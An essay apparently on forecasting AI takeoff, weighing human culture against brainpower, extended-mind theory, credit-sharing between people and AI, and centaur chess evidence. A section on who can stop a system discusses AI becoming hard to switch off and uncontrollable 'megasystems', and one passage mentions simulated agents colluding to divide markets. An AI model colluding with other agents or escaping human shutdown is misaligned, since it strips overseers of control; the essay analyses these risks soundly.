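| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
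| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The copying task makes up a third of the social score, although each participant had only three tries at it. Without this task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks would fall from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

The tie on physical tasks is less solid. The chimpanzees were much better at using the stick, while the children were better at three tasks that required reasoning about causes, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one kind. That would be closer to the broad ability that believers in a single scale describe.

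The tests may also be poor at detecting what a bigger brain adds. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* and *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* found that animals with much smaller brains do about as well as apes on tests like these. The comparison was also between toddlers and much older chimpanzees, whose average age was ten. A ten-year-old child would do far better than a toddler, but would also have had years of schooling, so testing children at a different age wouldn't cleanly separate the effect of their brains from that of culture.

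The study is fairly good evidence that the human advantage began with particular skills rather than with being better at everything. Most of the apes failed to copy a solution that someone had just shown them, even though they had grown up in close contact with people. This isn't evidence that brains matter little, because copying others depends on the brain.

### The collective brain

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) compares a society to a brain and its members to neurons. It argues that new ideas come mostly from luck, small improvements and combinations of older ideas, so a society's inventiveness depends heavily on how its members are connected. For example, at least 22 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection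 after reading the same essay on population by Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands.

Muthukrishna and Henrich also respond to Crivello's example of Einstein, who outdid better-placed physicists while working in a patent office. Some of the patents Einstein examined were for ways to synchronise time, a problem that later featured in his thought experiments. This makes the discovery less mysterious, but other people must have read similar patents without discovering relativity. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they rely on chosen examples because nobody has systematically counted where inventions come from.

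The theory is more precise about how a group keeps or loses a skill. In a model by Henrich (2004), young people try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most end up worse than that person, but in a large group a few end up better, and the next generation copies them. The average change in skill per generation is:

Δz = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

- N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
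- α (alpha) is how far a typical learner falls short of the person copied.
- β (beta) is how widely the learners' results vary.
- p is the share of learning that comes from the most skilled person instead of from parents.
- 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed distribution of copying errors.

Suppose α is 6, β is 1 and everyone copies the most skilled person. Skill then falls by about 0.8 per generation in a group of 100 and rises by about 1.5 in a group of 1,000. The break-even size is about 227 people. If better teaching reduced α to 4, the break-even size would fall to about 31.

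### The dispute over population size

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have lost complex skills after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reply in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that archaeologists know of only one type of artefact the Tasmanians stopped making, a bone point, which was easier to make than the bark canoes and woven baskets they kept making. This seriously weakens the theory's best-known example. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues responded in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depends on Tasmania, and they left discussion of it to a separate paper.

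Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size has no effect if children learn only from their parents. This holds in the formula, where Δz is 0 when p is 0. But Henrich and colleagues point out that when p is above zero, its value changes only the speed of the gain or loss, not the direction. They also cite evidence that people in such societies later learn from the most successful hunters and healers.

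Studies of real toolkits disagree about the theory that larger populations have more complex tools. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) found that Pacific islands with fewer people had simpler fishing tools, but it covered only ten groups. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of tool parts. An earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups had found no such effect. According to Vaesen and colleagues, only two of the eight studies that also tested a rival explanation support the theory.

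Henrich and colleagues reply that a headcount is the wrong measure, because a small group that trades with its neighbours can learn from all of them. In the model from *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023), an isolated group of 200 people has about 40 tools. Contact with a group of 400 raises this to about 135, even though fewer than one person moves between the groups every 300 time steps. The model makes the generous assumption that each migrant knows how to make every tool their group has.

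Unrecorded contact could therefore explain the conflicting results, but it could also explain away almost any other exception, which makes the theory hard to test in the field.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, but their results conflict too. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite three sets of experiments in which people did better at complicated tasks when they could learn from more predecessors. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite for paper planes. Over successive generations, the planes flew further if each participant had one predecessor to copy, but not if there were two or four, perhaps because people couldn't keep so many designs in mind.

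It seems safe to say that people depend on shared knowledge that none of them could recreate alone. The claim that more people reliably produce better technology is much less certain, which is one reason not to forecast AI progress simply by counting AI researchers.

### What bigger brains added

Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky treats this as evidence that extra brainpower was becoming more valuable:

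1. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution favours more of it only while the benefit exceeds the cost.
2. If each addition had been worth less than the last, brains would soon have stopped growing.
3. They kept growing, so the benefit of extra tissue must have been rising, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving.

The second step of the argument assumes that a big brain stayed equally hard to sustain. Muthukrishna and Henrich describe how cooking and better hunting tools gave people more calories, which made a big brain easier to sustain. Culture could also have made a big brain more useful, because a large memory helps more when there is more to learn from other people. We can't distinguish these explanations from Yudkowsky's using fossil skulls. In any case, natural selection favors brains that help people leave surviving descendants, and a brain that is better at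 this need not be better at physics by the same amount.

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that brains and culture drove each other's growth. Larger brains could store more knowledge, which helped people find more food, which supported larger brains and larger groups. The conditions they list for this process to begin include accurate copying and "smart ancestors", since somebody has to discover something worth copying. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) reports a simulation in which animals that began by learning mostly on their own almost never developed cumulative culture unless their copying was nearly perfect.

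This may be why other apes have some culture but have not built on it as humans have. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group in which the actions of several chimpanzees combined to produce a new technique, which others then learned by watching. To accumulate technology, chimpanzees would have to do this repeatedly without losing the earlier steps.

Chollet points out that children who grow up in the wild never fully learn language or other human behaviour, so human brains evidently need culture to develop. Yudkowsky replies that brains also need light to develop normal vision, yet nobody concludes that the ability to see is stored in the light. Evolution could rely on both light and culture because nearly every child had both. The need for culture therefore doesn't establish how much of human ability comes from culture. Culture clearly supplies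 far more than a signal to start developing, though, since nobody is born knowing the design of a steam engine.

### Why neither has a fixed share of the credit

If brains and culture multiply each other, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of human ability comes from each. Suppose a group's power equals its brainpower times its culture. If brainpower rises from 1 to 3 and culture from 1 to 100, power rises from 1 to 300.

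| Which improves first | Gain from brains | Gain from culture |
|---|---|---|
| Brains | 2 | 297 |
| Culture | 200 | 99 |

Both rows have the same start and finish, but brains get less than 1% of the credit in the first and about two-thirds in the second. Crivello guesses that the century people are born in accounts for 99% of their control over their environment. That may be right as a comparison between people of different centuries, who have similar brains, but it doesn't show what a better brain would add.

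Under this simple formula, a better mind would also be worth far more today than in the Stone Age, because it would have much more to work with. But the formula ignores bottlenecks, so it probably overstates the difference.

Culture also changes individual minds, so a person's cognitive ability comes partly from other people's inventions. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute the large rise in IQ scores over the last century partly to better cultural tools for thinking. They also report that an average American knows roughly ten times as many words as a member of a small-scale society.

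### What AI can inherit

Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so a new model starts with more recorded knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime. On the collective-brain account, this should make AI inventive, because many new ideas come from combining old ones that no one person had known together. A model trained on both chemistry journals and shipping manuals has ideas from both fields to combine. Evidence that culture is important to human ability can therefore support a faster takeoff as well as a slower one.

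AI can also pass on what it learns without the losses in Henrich's model. An exact copy of a trained model has every skill of the original, so α is 0 and even a single computer can preserve a skill that a small human group would lose. But exact copies don't vary, so β is also 0 and the formula gives no improvement. Copying lets a company use a discovery a million times at once, but the next discovery has to come from further training, experiments or a search for new ideas.

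A lack of variety could weaken a group of AIs. A thousand copies of one model may share the same blind spot, and if they exchange results immediately, they may all follow the first promising idea. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite models and experiments in which too many connections made a group's ideas too similar, although they think human societies are still far from that point. Developers could reduce the problem by training models differently from one another or keeping some groups apart for a while.

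The written record is also incomplete. People often follow practices without knowing why they work, so their instructions may omit the part that matters. An experienced technician may be able to tell by looking at a sample that something has gone wrong, but may never have written down what to look for.

Some famous discoveries depended on physical accidents. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some touched a hot stove, and Percy Spencer got the idea for the microwave oven when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Both men were handling equipment or materials, and Goodyear already knew what was wrong with ordinary rubber. An AI that only reads reports would miss any accident that nobody thought worth reporting.

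Cameras, sensors and robots could narrow this gap. Once one robot had learned a manual skill, others of the same design could copy it without years of apprenticeship. The first robot would still have to practise in real time. AI would therefore probably inherit laboratory skills later than written knowledge, but then spread them much faster than people do.

### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky uses Kasparov's 1999 win over an online crowd to argue that human minds combine badly. Four chess masters led the crowd, which had thousands of times as much brain tissue as Kasparov. He blames the low bandwidth of human speech, and suggests that a machine would not need a thousand times the processing power of one brain to beat a thousand people.

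One game is weak evidence, and chess suits a single mind unusually well. The crowd could make only one move at a time and chose it by vote, so a brilliant suggestion could lose to a more popular one. In science, by contrast, a thousand laboratories can each test a different material, and one success may be enough.

How a group organises itself also matters. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart* that scientific, legal and political institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". A team that let its strongest player choose every move would have played at least as well as that player, no matter how many others joined.

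The game is even weaker evidence against the importance of culture, because Kasparov and the crowd had both learned from generations of earlier players. It does suggest that takeoff forecasters shouldn't assume humanity's combined brainpower is the sum of individual people's brainpower.

### AlphaGo Zero and the rules of the game

AlphaGo Zero is a more serious challenge, because it surpassed human players without learning from human play, whereas the original AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system, which he calls "AGI Zero", could not do the same with scientific investigation or reasoning. He adds that human civilisation also taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens".

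AlphaGo Zero's result shows that a machine with enough practice can do without centuries of accumulated human skill. A person playing ten games a day would need about 270 years to play a million games, while a program can play many at once. AlphaGo Zero replaced one tradition, the human study of Go, but it still relied on human culture for its chips, its learning methods and the rules of the game.

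The larger difference from science is that AlphaGo Zero was given the rules, while scientists are often trying to discover them. The program could calculate exactly what position each move would lead to, and each game ended with a clear winner. If a simulation contains a mistaken theory of how a drug affects the liver, an AI could get better only at treating simulated patients, however long it practised.

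| | Go | Computer-checked mathematics | Testing a new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the rules known? | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| What counts as success? | Winning the game | A valid proof | Better health without serious harm |
| How long does a result take? | Seconds or minutes for a program | Usually seconds or minutes once the proof is in code | Often years |
| Can a program create its own practice? | Yes | Yes | Only in an imperfect simulation |

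Mathematics is therefore much closer to Go than medicine is, although a proof checker can't be used to judge which theorems are worth proving. Civilisation's "self-play" was mostly like the last column. People planted crops, built bridges and treated the sick, then waited to see what happened.

An AI can start from the written results of those trials, so it would not have to repeat them all. Yudkowsky also makes the fair point that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot. A better scientist might need three rounds of experiments where people would need ten. That would shorten the work from 50 years to 15 if each round were a five-year drug trial, or from ten weeks to three if each were a week-long test of a new way to train AI.

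## How to describe a system made of people and AI

Before comparing the abilities of people and AI, we have to decide what to count as part of each. A scientist who needs fewer rounds of experiments still needs a laboratory, and an AI that designs experiments needs people to maintain its computers. If a chemist finds a new drug with the help of a language model, we could credit the chemist, the model, the pair, their company or the whole of chemistry.

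### A person and everything the person has learned to use

Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), treated a person at work as one system with four kinds of aid. Engelbart, an engineer who later invented the computer mouse, listed them as follows:

- **Artefacts** are physical objects for handling things or symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- **Language** includes the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them.
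- **Methodology** is the person's procedures and strategies for solving problems.
- **Training** makes the person skilled enough to use the other three.

On this description, anyone who copes well in a modern society is already heavily augmented before touching a computer. Engelbart's example is writing a memo. A person can plan and compose a short one in their head, but a long one takes several drafts, so pencil and paper become part of the planning. Someone also has to decide which step comes next. Engelbart called this the "executive capability", which includes planning, selecting and supervising.

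Engelbart then imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. It would save some typing, but its larger effect would be on how people work. A writer who can rearrange text easily can start with a jumble of ideas and keep more elaborate notes, which makes harder projects manageable. Measuring only the typing time saved would miss most of the benefit, just as early studies of electric motors would have missed the gains that came once owners redesigned their factories.

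Engelbart also tried the reverse and tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and anyone in a hurry had to write larger. Engelbart speculated that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept records so differently that its commerce and government would have been different too. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment. It shows ability falling while the brain stays the same, but it can't show what a better brain would do with an ordinary pencil.

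Engelbart traced a computer's skill down from program statements to machine commands, circuits and transistors, and found no single part that had it. He concluded that the skill came from how the parts were organised. By the same reasoning, the extra intelligence of a person with tools belongs to the whole system. In this sense, Engelbart wrote, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been "going on for centuries".

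This framework is most useful to someone who wants to improve a system, because it lists four things they can change. It is less useful for measuring a system's performance. Engelbart admitted that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of the whole, so people would have to experiment. The framework also fits AI agents awkwardly, because an agent that plans a project, chooses its tools and checks the results does much of the executive work itself. One can still call the agent an artefact, but then "a person with artefacts" describes both a novelist with a pencil and a manager who approves an agent's plan without reading it.

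### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, went further and argued that some tools are literally parts of a person's mind. Their first example was Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling blocks to fit them into gaps. Turning a block with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a block will fit, not just to place it. If a brain implant turned the image as fast as the button does, few people would deny that its work was part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

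Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They list four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind:

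1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

They think the fourth condition may be unnecessary, since people might acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They answer the objection that a notebook is too easy to lose by saying that brains also fail temporarily, in sleep or drunkenness, and that reliable access is what matters. Another person, such as a spouse who remembers everyone's names, could also play the notebook's role.

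The main objection is that being closely connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, point out that nerves act directly on muscles without being part of them. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. They propose that a cognitive process must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. Otto's notes would fail this test, because ink marks have meaning only by convention. Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognition.

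Some of their supporting evidence is out of date. They observed that brains can process language, recognise faces and drive cars, while consumer electronics could not. Software can now do all three, although this doesn't prove that it works the way brains do.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind confuses connection with membership, but they add the condition that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its meaningful activity. A person and a chatbot together would probably not meet this condition, because only the person has to answer for the chatbot's mistakes in a report.

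Whether an AI can be part of a person's mind matters little for the takeoff debate. Better AI either raises some people's individual cognitive ability or gives them a better tool, and they can build the same things in either case. But the argument shows that "the human mind" may be a less fixed standard than the single-scale view assumes.

### Applying the notebook test to AI

Generative AI does not easily meet the third condition. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically accept a language model's output, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this condition implies that the model comes closest to being part of the mind for people who trust it too much. The fourth condition also fails when the model produces an answer that its user has never seen before.

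*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers an older term, "AI extenders", which does not require automatic trust. It also warns of dangers that notebooks hardly pose, such as the user's own ability weakening or someone using the extender to manipulate them.

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) suggests a category, "midtended" cognition, between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend outside the body. An example might be a writer who accepts a sentence that an AI proposes. The writer didn't plan the sentence, but also didn't look it up the way Otto looks up an address. The term may not catch on, but this kind of writing is now very common, and neither older description fits it well.

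Clark has also worked on the reverse question of whether an AI could have an extended mind. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes "Digital Andy", a language model connected to a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. The database resembles Otto's notebook, except that Otto decides when to open his notebook, while the app, not the model, triggers each search of the database.

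The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though it notes that this is the lead author's judgement and that its three authors disagree about how much the difference matters. The objection doesn't apply to newer models, because they can decide for themselves when to search a database or run a calculator.

This makes "AI alone" as ambiguous as "a person alone". Many of today's models rely on outside tools, and Krakauer partly attributes the changing pattern of their test scores to models shifting reasoning onto those tools. To compare a person and an AI fairly, we have to specify which tools each may use, because comparing a mathematician without paper to an AI with a calculator is a poor test of either.

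### Tools that build a skill and tools that replace it

The descriptions so far concern what a person can do while using a tool. In his 2016 Nautilus essay *Will A.I. Harm Us?*, David Krakauer asked what the person can still do after losing the tool. Expert abacus users can eventually calculate with a mental image of the abacus instead. Krakauer calls such tools "complementary" and counts slide rules and maps among them. He calls mechanical calculators, satellite navigation and machine learning "competitive", because people who lose them are no better at the task than when they started.

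In a 2016 post for IEET, a technology ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher found these definitions imprecise and offered a sharper one. He defined a complementary tool as one that improves performance and that, once mastered, lets a person perform at a similar level with a mental equivalent of the tool.

Suppose two people can each solve 20 sums in ten minutes unaided, and 60 with a tool. One uses an abacus and the other a calculator. After a year of practice, the abacus user might solve 55 unaided, while the calculator user still solves 20, or fewer if the skill has faded. Testing them only with their tools would not reveal this difference.

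The distinction depends on how people use a tool as well as on the tool itself. A student who asks a language model to find the mistakes in a proof may get better at proofs, while one who asks it to write the proof probably won't. Losing a skill isn't always a problem, since few people regret being unable to calculate with a slide rule. The loss matters more if the tool may fail, if someone has to check its work, or if its owner has different interests from its user. Krakauer mainly worries that apps will reduce people's autonomy by making decisions for them, as when a health tracker chooses what its user orders from a menu.

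Under Danaher's definition, a trained person can eventually do about as well without a complementary tool, so such a tool can't raise performance far above what a trained brain can do alone. An AI whose work is far beyond any person's must therefore be competitive in that work, even if people learn something from watching it.

### Five versions of the same question

Clark and Chalmers ask what belongs to one person's mind, whereas studies of "distributed cognition" start from a group. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that such studies look at how work is spread across people, objects and established practices. On a ship, for example, one sailor may take bearings, another record them and a third plot them on a chart, so that the crew knows where the ship is though no member has done the whole calculation.

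Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding how they affected the economy. They call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe. That seems right for managing grain, but the scribe could also hold a conversation and cook dinner, so here too, which one is more intelligent depends on the task.

"Is AI smarter than humans?" therefore becomes a different question for each unit of analysis.

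| AI compared with | What the question becomes | Answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person without tools | Does AI do better at this mental task? | Yes for chess and many written tests, but not for every task |
| A person with an AI assistant | Would the AI do as well without the person? | It depends on the task, and in chess the person adds almost nothing |
| A research team | Can AI agents do the team's projects unaided? | Partly: OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours |
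| A firm | Can AI also do the planning, manage the suppliers and win customers' trust? | Not in general, and people at OpenAI still do most of the high-level planning |
| Civilisation | Could AI keep going and improve without people? | No, because people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories |

People who give opposite answers may be thinking of different rows. Good's argument starts in the first row, with a machine that surpasses any individual, and Vinding's starts in the last. The last row also needs something like Genewein and colleagues' 2010 cut-off for technology, since AI can hardly surpass a civilisation that already includes it.

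A forecast should therefore state its unit and use it throughout. An AI that beats every unaided mathematician has passed the first row, but this doesn't show that it has passed the fourth.

### Societies of people and agents

Several recent writers expect advanced intelligence to belong to a large society of people and AIs rather than to one machine. Evans and colleagues imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. People and agents would form groups called "centaurs", in which one person directs many agents, one AI serves many people, or many of each work together. Someone might join and leave several of these groups in a day.

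On this view, rules matter as much as the abilities of each member. Evans and colleagues give the example of a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, regardless of who fills them. They want similar roles for AI agents because they doubt that people can correct billions of agents one at a time.

*GPT is all you need* proposes "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence spread across people and AI agents in continuous partnership, with human minds as "irreplaceable components". But the takeoff debate is about whether people are irreplaceable, and a definition can't settle that. A society of agents doesn't have to include people. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats societies made only of AI agents as a subject in their own right, and mentions simulations in which competing agents colluded to divide up markets. Drexler's collection of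 AI services could likewise run with many people or few.

Calling a system a society usefully draws attention to its rules, conflicts and alliances, but we can find out whether it needs its human members only by asking what would happen without them.

### Dividing the credit

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines two kinds of success for a person working with AI. "Augmentation" means the pair does better than the person alone. "Synergy" means the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. An experiment that doesn't test the AI alone can show augmentation but not synergy. In the experiments analysed in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), people with AI achieved augmentation but not synergy on average.

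Neither term describes how much each partner contributes. Removing each partner in turn and measuring the lost output can overstate their combined contribution. Suppose a person alone produces 2 units of work, a tool alone produces 0, and the two together produce 10. Output falls by 10 without the person and by 8 without the tool. These losses add up to 18, more than the total output, because both include the 8 units that need both partners.

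Measuring contributions by removal can also give too little credit. If the person and the tool could each produce all 10 units alone, removing either one would not reduce output, so neither would get any credit. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) deals with a similar problem in training language models, where several attempts at a question may find the same solution.

A standard remedy is the Shapley value, which averages what each partner adds over every order in which they could arrive:

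1. If the person arrives first, the person adds 2 and the tool then adds 8.
2. If the tool arrives first, the tool adds 0 and the person then adds 10.
3. The person's average is (2 + 10)/2 = 6, and the tool's is (8 + 0)/2 = 4.

The shares now add up to 10. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) cites a proof that only this way of dividing the total meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, a partner who never adds anything must get nothing, partners who always add the same amount must get the same share, and a partner's share of two kinds of output combined must equal the sum of their shares of each.

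Now suppose that the tool improves until it can produce 9 units alone, while the pair still produces 10.

| | Earlier tool | Later tool |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 2 | 2 |
| Tool alone | 0 | 9 |
| Both together | 10 | 10 |
| Loss without the person | 10 | 1 |
| Loss without the tool | 8 | 8 |
| Person's share | 6 | 1.5 |
| Tool's share | 4 | 8.5 |

The total is still 10, so anyone who tracked only output would see no change. But the person has gone from indispensable to almost unnecessary, and an employer who pays the person more than 1 unit would now save money by using the tool alone. The pair still has synergy in the sense that together they produce 10, more than the 9 the tool produces alone. They no longer have it by the dictionary definition Engelbart used for "synergism", which requires the total to be greater than the sum of what the two can do separately, now 11.

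The losses are the better guide to whether AI could continue without people, while the shares are more useful for dividing credit or pay. The shares depend on a convention about fairness, and a share of 6 doesn't mean that the person did 60% of the work. The same averaging would divide the 299-unit gain in the example of brains and culture into 101 for brains and 198 for culture, but we would learn nothing new about human evolution from that division.

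The calculation also becomes impractical for large groups. A team of ten has 1,024 possible combinations of members, counting the empty one, and a manager would need to know the output of each. Nobody can test a whole civilisation this way, but researchers can look for cases in which AI takes over a whole job and record how much output changes when the people leave.

### Who sets the goals and who can stop the system

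A partner's contribution is also a poor guide to who is in charge. Suppose that in one laboratory a scientist chooses the question and an AI agent plans and analyses the experiments. In another, the agent chooses the question and the scientist only mixes the chemicals, because no robot there can do it. Each laboratory might produce 10 units with its scientist and none without, but only the first scientist decides what the work is for. A company's chair may add nothing to this week's output and still have the power to end a project.

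One can describe control by asking who chooses the goal, who picks the steps, who checks the results and who can stop the work. Engelbart's concept of executive capability covers picking the steps and checking the results. He took it for granted that human purposes would direct the whole system, which was reasonable given the tools of his time.

People may also have the power to stop a system but find it hard to use. If a company would lose 8 of its 10 units by switching off an AI while its competitors kept theirs running, its managers might hesitate even with good reason to worry. A larger network may have no single off switch, because each company might be able to turn off only its own service. Schneider (2024) argues that many people are becoming nodes in a "global brain network", and warns that separate companies' AI services could organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that existing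 safety methods can't control.

Evans and colleagues suggest having AI systems that serve different parties check one another. A labour department's AI, for example, could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination. This may be the only way to inspect systems that work too fast for people, but someone has to make sure the inspecting AI is reliable and that officials can act on what it finds.

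People have a simpler kind of control over a system when its work depends on them. In the example, the person using the earlier tool could stop all the work by going home. With the later tool, 9 of the 10 units would continue, and the person could stop them only through ownership, the law or access to the off switch.

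## Whether people using AI can match AI working alone

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that many tools will leave their users with as little to do as the later tool in that example. Their 2025 claim that AI is not usefully more intelligent than people acting with its help comes with three predictions that evidence could refute:

1. AI will leave people far behind, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world mental tasks.
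2. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections.
3. AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest.

They make the last two predictions especially for teams of people with simple automated tools.

One of their reasons is that the main human handicap is speed, which matters in chess but not in most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. Their other reason is that some tasks have "irreducible error". Elections, for example, depend partly on chance, so even the best possible forecaster would often be wrong, and they think trained people are already close to that level of accuracy.

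A person can match an AI by deferring to it, so the useful question is whether the person's involvement makes the result better than the AI's alone (synergy) or worse.

### How long people helped chess programs

In freestyle chess, entrants may consult any program during a game or let a program play by itself. Players who consult programs are called "centaurs". *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that in tournaments from 2005 to 2008, centaurs did better than the best people and the best programs playing alone. Centaur players said they knew which decisions they handled better than their program, even though the program was the stronger player overall.

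The evidence from the quality of their moves is less clear. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by programs alone in the same years, using a 2013 program to evaluate the moves. Freestyle performances took 85 of the top 100 places for how often the move played was the one that program rated best, but they were slightly worse on two measures of error size.

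By 2014, centaurs' advantage over programs playing alone was hard to distinguish from luck. Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against these programs, drawn 59 and lost 13. That is 56% of the points, but the centaurs had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with an equal split they would have scored about 54%. They gained from preparing openings, comparing programs and choosing which positions to analyze for longer. They lost time entering moves by hand and sometimes made mistakes.

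Three years later, centaurs and programs playing alone were almost level. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a thread on a computer chess forum, Ozymandias rated the entrants in a tournament he or she was also playing in. Among those with at least 15 games, two programs led with ratings of 2600 and 2594, followed by two centaurs with 2589 and 2588. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought that centaurs played better, but by too little to matter. These are one participant's informal ratings, but results in correspondence chess suggest the same conclusion.

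Correspondence chess players can take days over a move and may use any program. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) says a hard-working person could once calculate further ahead than the programs. In one game, the programs recommended a line that won a pawn but led to an endgame White could not win. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for the programs of the time to find. Such chances became very rare after programs based on neural networks arrived.

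Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, which ended in 2022. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reported that, apart from forfeits and a clerical error, its roughly 120 games produced only one win. The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins resulted from one player's death, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

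No program took part alone, so these draws don't directly show that people add nothing. But they show that human effort hardly ever gives one well-equipped player an advantage over another. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game and still drew it. Chess is also probably a draw with perfect play, so once programs play almost perfectly, no one can add much.

For a while, the person's main job in centaur chess was to choose between programs that disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) notes that this choice matters again because today's leading programs work on different principles, but that a program now makes the choice instead of a person.

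### Experiments that compare people, AI and both

The usual starting point for evidence beyond chess is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The table gives the average effects as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

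| Performance of people with AI | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the stronger partner, human or AI, would have done better alone. The experiments are old, and only about a tenth of the results concern open-ended work such as writing. The contrast between the last two rows is more likely to persist than the averages, because the AI is now more often the stronger partner.

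In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers reached only 69%. In the same experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. If people's and the AI's mistakes on the hotel reviews were independent, at least one of them was right about 88% of the time. The people judging the reviews had useful knowledge but could not tell when to rely on it.

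In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave each partner the parts of the task that suited it. In those, the combination did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, but three experiments were too few to rule out chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although researchers had studied both heavily.

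Teams did better in a medical study. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because doctors and AI made different kinds of mistakes.

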